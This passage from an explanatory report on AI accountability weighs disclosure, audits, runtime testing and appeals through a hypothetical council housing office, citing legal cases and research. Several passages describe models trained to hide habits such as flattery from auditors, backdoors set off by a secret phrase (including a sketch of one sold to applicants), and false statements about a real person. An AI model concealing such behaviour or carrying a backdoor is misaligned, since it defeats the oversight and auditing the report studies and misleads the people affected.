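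Complaints to regulators about false statements have moved more slowly. In April 2024 noyb, a Vienna privacy group, complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI had replied that it could not correct the date and could only block answers about the person. The Austrian authority passed the case to the Irish regulator, which was still handling it in March 2025.

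That month noyb brought a far more serious complaint in Norway. ChatGPT had told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, an ordinary citizen, that he had murdered two of his children, and had mixed the story with correct details about his family and home town. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output, adjust the model and pay a fine. By then, a product update had made ChatGPT search the web for information about people, and it no longer repeated the story. The update solved Holmen's immediate problem without any ruling on his complaint, but noyb argued that the false information might remain in the model.

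#### Public decisions and jobs

In January 2023, a Colombian judge consulted ChatGPT while deciding whether a health insurer must cover costs for an autistic child. The Constitutional Court reviewed the case in judgment T-323 of 2024 and found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached the decision before asking the chatbot. The decision stood, but the court told the judiciary's governing body to write guidelines on AI for all judges, which that body did in December 2024.

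In July 2025, a federal judge in New York temporarily blocked the mass cancellation of humanities grants held by members of the Authors Guild, on free-speech grounds. Evidence that emerged later in the case showed that government staff had given ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked whether each one related to diversity, equity and inclusion. The grant holders did not need to prove that ChatGPT had made mistakes, because they objected to the test it was applying. They had the backing of organisations that could afford to sue, and they learned about ChatGPT's role through the lawsuit, not from the letters that ended their grants.

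The leading American employment case, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns software that screens job applicants, and no court has found that the software relied on an LLM. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let an age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. The judge decided who could join the case, not whether the software discriminates. The decision still matters for people who could never have challenged a rejection alone, because they could learn almost nothing about a screening tool from one rejected application but may find a pattern in thousands.

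#### When challenges fail at scale

Two older scandals show how a system of appeals can exist, and even produce correct decisions, without stopping the harm. Neither involved an LLM.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran until 2019, estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, then demanded repayment of supposed debts. People with irregular work often owed nothing. Some appealed, and from 2017 members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The government accepted those results for the individuals and did not appeal to a higher body. The rulings were not published, so other people could not cite them, and the scheme continued for more than two years. It took about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. A class action settled in 2020 secured A$112 million in compensation in addition to refunds.

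In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back whole years of benefit, often over small errors. The authority used a risk-scoring model to select some applications for checks. Parents could go to court, but until 2019 the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law on which the authority based its demands. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of a group of these families and recommended compensation, but could not impose it. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

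Australians could win their appeals, but their wins changed nothing for anyone else. Dutch parents often could not win, because the court applied the same harsh rule as the tax authority. A housing office would repeat the Australian mistake on a small scale if it corrected each case where the summary left out a letter but never changed its prompt. It would be closer to the Dutch failure if its reviewers relied on the summary as if it were the full file.

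### Routes that don't depend on one person's appeal

Several other bodies can take up a fault that affects many people. They differ in who may approach them and what they can order.

| Route | Who can use it | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw report to a developer or deployer | Anyone who finds a flaw | A repair, if the company agrees |
| Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, England | People affected by a council's fault, or someone acting for them | Recommendations, such as an apology, a payment, a fresh decision or a change of procedure |
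| Data protection authority, EU | The person whose data is involved, or a non-profit group acting for them | Binding orders to correct or erase data or stop using it, and fines |
| Market surveillance authority under the EU's AI Act | Anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the act | Orders to correct or withdraw a system, but no new decision for the complainant |
| Class action | People with similar claims, through a few representatives | Damages or a court order, often after years |

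*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) contains the most developed proposal for reporting flaws in general-purpose models. It draws on computer security, where outsiders have long had established ways to report a weakness and some legal protection when they do, while AI has little of either. The paper proposes a standard report form, reporting programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a centre that passes reports to everyone affected, since the same flaw often appears in several companies' models.

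A coordinating centre would be particularly useful to a small deployer. If one council discovered that a model tends to skip scanned attachments, every other council using that model would want to know the same day. Under the proposal, however, those who report a flaw can request a repair but can't compel one. A developer will probably act quickly on a flaw that helps criminals, but may be less interested in one that affects a few hundred housing files.

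The ombudsman is the claimant's nearest free route and can consider whether the same fault harmed other people. Councils usually follow its recommendations but don't have to. The ombudsman looks for fault in how the council acted and does not simply replace the council's decision with its own, so a claimant who needs a home next week should still ask for the statutory review.

Class actions suit harms that are too small or too hidden for anyone to pursue alone, but they need a lawyer willing to wait. The case against UnitedHealth began in 2023, and in February 2025 a judge allowed only the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith to go ahead. For patients who needed nursing care within days of leaving hospital, any payment will come too late to help them get it, although it may make insurers more careful.

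### Re-reviewing the decisions nobody appealed

Whether appeals reach the people who are harmed is unusually easy to settle, because the deployer already holds the evidence. It can settle the question by re-reviewing a random sample of the decisions that nobody challenged, much as the inspector general did with a random sample of all refusals.

Suppose the housing office refuses 1,000 applicants in a year. A hundred ask for a review, and 60 win. The office then draws 300 of the other 900 refusals at random, and independent reviewers find that 30 of them, or 10%, were wrong. At that rate, about 90 of the 900 people who didn't ask for a review would have been wrongly refused. Reviews would therefore have reached 60 of about 150 wrongly refused people, or 40%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true share would probably lie between a third and a half.

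If the share were 90%, the critics' main objection would not hold for that office. If it were 10%, supporters of contestability should accept that a better-worded letter about the right to review would hardly be enough, and that the council ought to send some refusals to a second officer automatically. The office could also compare the people who appealed with those who were wrongly refused but did not. If the second group included many more applicants with poor English or serious illness, the council would know whom to help.

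The same exercise could measure how much reviewers defer to the tool. Half the reviewers, chosen at random, would receive only the original file, and the other half would also receive the tool's summary and recommendation. If the second group found noticeably fewer wrongful refusals in similar cases, the tool would be influencing their decisions. Some cases should contain a known fault, such as a letter researchers had removed from the summary, so that the results would not depend entirely on reviewers' opinions.

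Experienced officers are scarce, and a careful re-review of the 300 sampled files, at two hours each, would take 600 hours, about a third of one officer's working year. Councils would also have to reopen every wrongful refusal they found, which gives them a reason not to look, so the office probably shouldn't decide alone whether to run such a check. A regulator or ombudsman could choose the sample, as the inspector general did, and require the council to contact the applicants whose cases it had got wrong.

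## Whether the three approaches can do without disclosure

A council needs only the original files and some experienced officers to re-review its refusals, so it doesn't have to read any system cards. If outside audits, runtime tests and appeals all worked like this, they could replace disclosure. Pinacho-Davidson comes close to this position, arguing that scrutiny should move to the application because customers can't make a developer disclose anything.

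Brundage and colleagues see auditing as a supplement to disclosure. They suggest adding audit requirements to existing transparency laws, and think companies should publish more than they do now. Illinois combines the two in an act that requires yearly audits and imposes substantially the same core disclosure duties as the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

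Others argue that the alternatives depend on disclosure. Abraham and Bucknall call the present arrangement "transparency without verifiability", because companies publish long safety documents that outsiders can't match to the deployed model. They also want companies to disclose changes to their systems. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature. An auditor can verify a claim only if there is an accepted way to test it, and there is none for the claim that a powerful model won't try to escape human control. Cotra argues that nobody can develop standards for testing such claims while relying on judgements that outsiders can't inspect.

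Cotra's argument is strong for catastrophic risks but much weaker for a count of missing hospital letters.

### Whether someone must look inside the model

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad and colleagues accept that knowing how a model works internally is useful evidence about its safety, but they call it a fallacy to make that knowledge the deciding condition for using the model. They give two reasons. First, a model's ability varies between similar tasks, so approval should cover one use and not the model in general. In a field experiment they cite, consultants using AI did better at many tasks but were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer on one task beyond the AI's ability. Second, society has always licensed experts without understanding their brains. A surgeon must pass exams, practise under supervision and be monitored, and can be sued or struck off.

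Konrad and colleagues still want more disclosure. They want model cards and regulatory filings to include their six-part score, Verification Coverage, which covers a defined area of use, outputs that someone can check, monitoring, accountability, a route of appeal and a procedure for withdrawal. They would also publish test methods, scoring rules and types of failure, and withhold only sensitive tests, private data and material that could help an attacker.

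Recent experiments give some support to the view that auditors can check a model without seeing inside it. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. GPT-6 Astra, which could only request predictions from the models, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and a typical run took 16 minutes. However, 60% of the 1,089 checkable problems it reported failed a check against the model, mostly because the effect was real but too small to count. The audited models were also small statistical models with 25 inputs each, whereas an LLM accepts almost any text.

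In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on LLMs. They trained 56 models to have a hidden habit, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and not to admit it. An automated investigator identified the habit in 35.5% of runs through ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best prompting tool. None of the tools that read a model's internals did that well. But the best tool had the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, which many commercial services don't allow, so an auditor might still need special access.

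Konrad and colleagues rely most on a finding from *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which reports a 53-point gap between what a small LLM represented internally and its output. The model was given 400 short patient cases and flagged 45% of the dangerous ones. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal states scored 98.2% at separating dangerous cases from harmless ones.

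The gap is the difference between two figures that measure different things. The 45% is the share of dangerous cases that the model found, while the 98.2% is the chance that the classifier would rank a random dangerous case above a random harmless one. A fairer comparison sets the classifier to raise false alarms on 15.6% of harmless cases, as the model did. It must then catch at least (0.982 − 0.844) ÷ 0.156 ≈ 88% of the dangerous ones, so the gap is still at least 43 points. Part of that gap may come from the choice of cases. Doctors invented 132 of the 144 dangerous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages, so the classifier could have done fairly well just by telling invented text from real.

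Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the model's answers by changing its internal states. The best method corrected 19 of the 79 answers that had missed a danger, but it made 4 of 65 correct answers wrong. Konrad and colleagues conclude that understanding a model doesn't give people control over it.

The best reply comes from the same experiment, in which the model's internal states revealed dangers that its answers left out. This matters because someone deciding whether to release a model needs to detect danger more than to repair it. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on deliberate tampering, adds that inspecting a model's internals can often reveal a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger) when tests of outputs miss it. Even Konrad and colleagues accept that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect a deceptive aim. A bad result from such an inspection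 should therefore be enough to stop the release of a model with wide powers, though for the housing office's summaries a count of missing letters is usually a sufficient check.

### What each approach must be told

Each approach needs information that somebody else holds, but the holder doesn't always have to publish it.

| Approach | What it needs | Who has it | Whether private access is enough |
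|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | The company's claims, the model, and records of tests and releases | Developer or deployer | Yes for the evidence; the criteria, scope and conclusion must be public if outsiders are to rely on the audit |
| Runtime testing | The version name, notice of changes, and permission to test | Developer or hosting company | Yes for a customer with a good contract; no for an independent tester |
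| Contestability | That the office used a model, the reasons for the decision, the file, and how to appeal | Deployer | Yes for one person's case; others need published totals to see a pattern |

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much an auditor can do with confidential evidence. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

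METR had much wider access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR could say whether anything had been redacted and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, included a similar statement about redactions. Such a statement takes a sentence or two, and a law could easily require it.

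These reviews also depended on disclosure, because Anthropic had written a risk report for METR to examine. Reviews can also influence what a company discloses. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic report, and the second took account of changes METR expected in the company's public text.

A housing office can get version names and change notices through its contract if it has enough bargaining power. A small council may not, but a public log would give every customer the same information. Abraham and Bucknall note that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules on disclosing changes. They also found that none of the nine model companies they studied ties its content policy to particular versions. If a model began refusing to summarise files that mention domestic violence, a tester could not look up which policy had applied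 to which version.

To contest a decision, a person needs a letter explaining it more than a public website. American credit law requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. Konrad and colleagues note that the public still usually can't see how often appeals succeed or whether a lender's model is getting worse. Journalists and regulators need totals, which letters to individual applicants don't provide.

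### One silent update at the housing office

Suppose a large city's housing office makes 20,000 decisions a year, about 385 a week, and refuses 6,000 applicants. Wrongful refusals make up 1% of all decisions, or 200 a year. The provider then updates the model without notice, the summaries begin to omit more medical evidence, and the rate rises to 2%, so the office wrongly refuses about four more people a week.

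If an auditor visits once a year and last came the week before the update, about 200 extra people will have been wrongly refused by the next visit. If updates come at random times between audits, the average is about 100.

A weekly test of 2,300 representative files, six for every real one, has about an 80% chance of detecting the rise in each round. The chance of detecting it within two rounds is about 96% if the rounds are independent, and by then the update has harmed four to eight extra people. At five cents per file, running the tests costs about $6,000 a year, and preparing 2,300 realistic files would probably cost far more.

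Appeals are a weaker signal. If one in ten wrongly refused people asks for a review, the update leads to one extra request about every two and a half weeks. If one in twenty correctly refused applicants also asks, the office was already receiving about 310 requests a year and would hardly notice another 20.

The office would do better to count successful reviews. If reviewers always reached the right answer, successes would double from about 20 a year to 40. Over three months the office would see about ten instead of five, and a count that high would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. But by then the update would have harmed about 50 extra people. Since a review can take eleven weeks from the refusal, that number could reach about 90 before the office saw the results.

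| How the office finds out | Likely delay | Extra wrongful refusals by then |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice, followed by a test of the new version | None | Few or none |
| Weekly test | One or two weeks | 4 to 8 |
| Count of successful reviews | Three to six months | 50 to 90 |
| Yearly audit | Up to a year | Up to 200 |

Advance notice works best because the office can test the new version on its 2,300 files before any applicant depends on it, provided the old version stays available. Notice also lets the office run the full test less often. The DeepSeek alias that Abraham and Bucknall tracked switched versions about six times a year, so an office using such an alias could run the full test six times a year instead of 52. It would still want a small weekly check in case the provider made an unannounced change. The notice doesn't have to be public, but without it the office must keep testing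 for changes that the provider already knows about.

A delay also increases the work needed to put the harm right. After two weeks, the office would have about 230 refusals to reopen, which would take 460 hours at two hours each. After a year, it would have 6,000, which would take 12,000 hours.

### Failures that only one approach finds

Suppose an applicant has recently married. Her application is in her new name and her hospital letter is in her old one, so the document search doesn't connect them. If none of the 2,300 test files has an applicant who appears under two surnames, the office could run them every week for years without seeing this failure. The applicant notices it as soon as she reads that the council found no medical evidence. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) makes the general point that company staff have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers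 and users often see behaviour that controlled tests don't bring out. Once the applicant wins her review, the office can add files like hers to its test.

Suppose someone plants a backdoor by tampering with the model's training so that it recommends acceptance whenever a file contains a certain odd phrase, then sells the phrase to applicants. The office's test files won't contain the phrase. The buyers won't complain, and the people who wait longer for a home as a result won't know why. An auditor who can search the training data and examine the weights has some chance of finding the backdoor, but even in AuditBench, where the investigator needed no secret phrase, the best tool failed in 42% of runs.

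### Costs and powers

The cost of each approach falls on different people, and few of them can order a change to the model.

| Approach | Main cost | Speed | Who does the work | Who can order a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Low for a developer that already writes system cards | Mostly at release | Developer, then whoever reads the documents | Nobody just by reading; a state can seek penalties for a breach |
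| Outside audit | $300,000 to $600,000 for a basic audit of a frontier developer | Weeks to years | Auditor and company staff | The company's managers, under pressure from a regulator, insurer or buyer |
| Runtime testing | About $6,000 a year for runs in the example, plus files and staff | Days or weeks | Whoever runs the test | The office, for its own prompt and documents; the provider, for the model |
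| Contestability | About 620 officer hours a year in the example, at two hours a review | Up to eleven weeks | The affected person first, then a reviewer | The reviewer, for one decision |

A right to contest decisions looks cheap in a council's budget partly because claimants do much of the work unpaid. They have to find the mistake, collect the evidence and wait, perhaps without a home. Runtime testing gives that work to the office that chose the tool and can switch it off, so it is the fairer first approach to common faults.

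Audits of developers cost the most, but one audit can benefit thousands of customers. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by British and American government institutes has led developers to fix safety problems before release. The institutes couldn't order those fixes, but they found the problems early enough for the developers to act.

### When one safeguard excuses the lack of another

A company or council that adopts one of these measures may present it as a reason not to adopt the others. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have written a version of this excuse into law. As introduced, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would have shielded a developer from liability for a disaster that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or did $1 billion of damage, if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and followed the protocol before release.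 The bill excluded harm that the developer caused intentionally or recklessly, but a careless developer could still have escaped liability.

Under SB 3444, the documents could have contained little detail. The protocol needed only a high-level summary of the developer's tests. It also had to state "whether and how" outsiders would assess the risks, so a developer could have written that they would not. A developer could have skipped both documents if it expected no material difference between its model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic supported a rival one. Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass.

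Employers can use an audit as an excuse too. Konrad and colleagues observe that New York City's law on hiring tools requires a bias audit but gives a rejected applicant no meaningful way to challenge the tool's part in the decision. The law also doesn't say when an employer must stop using a tool that stays biased. An employer could therefore answer every complaint by pointing to its published audit.

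A council should still test the tool even if anyone can ask for a review, because in the example nine out of ten wrongly refused people never ask. It also should not dismiss the claimant's complaint just because the tool passed its weekly test.

Brundage and colleagues reasonably argue for giving audits some legal weight. The law on what counts as careful use of AI is unsettled, and a credible audit lets a company show in advance that it took reasonable care. A company that gets no credit for an audit also has less reason to pay for one. But they warn against protecting auditors from lawsuits in a way that leaves neither the developer nor the auditor liable for the harm.

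California's SB 813 avoids the worst of this by making a qualifying audit relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive. If a council produced a certificate in the claimant's case, the court would need to know which model snapshot, prompt and document search the certificate covered, and whether anyone had changed them before the refusal. If the council had no record of such changes, the certificate should count for very little.
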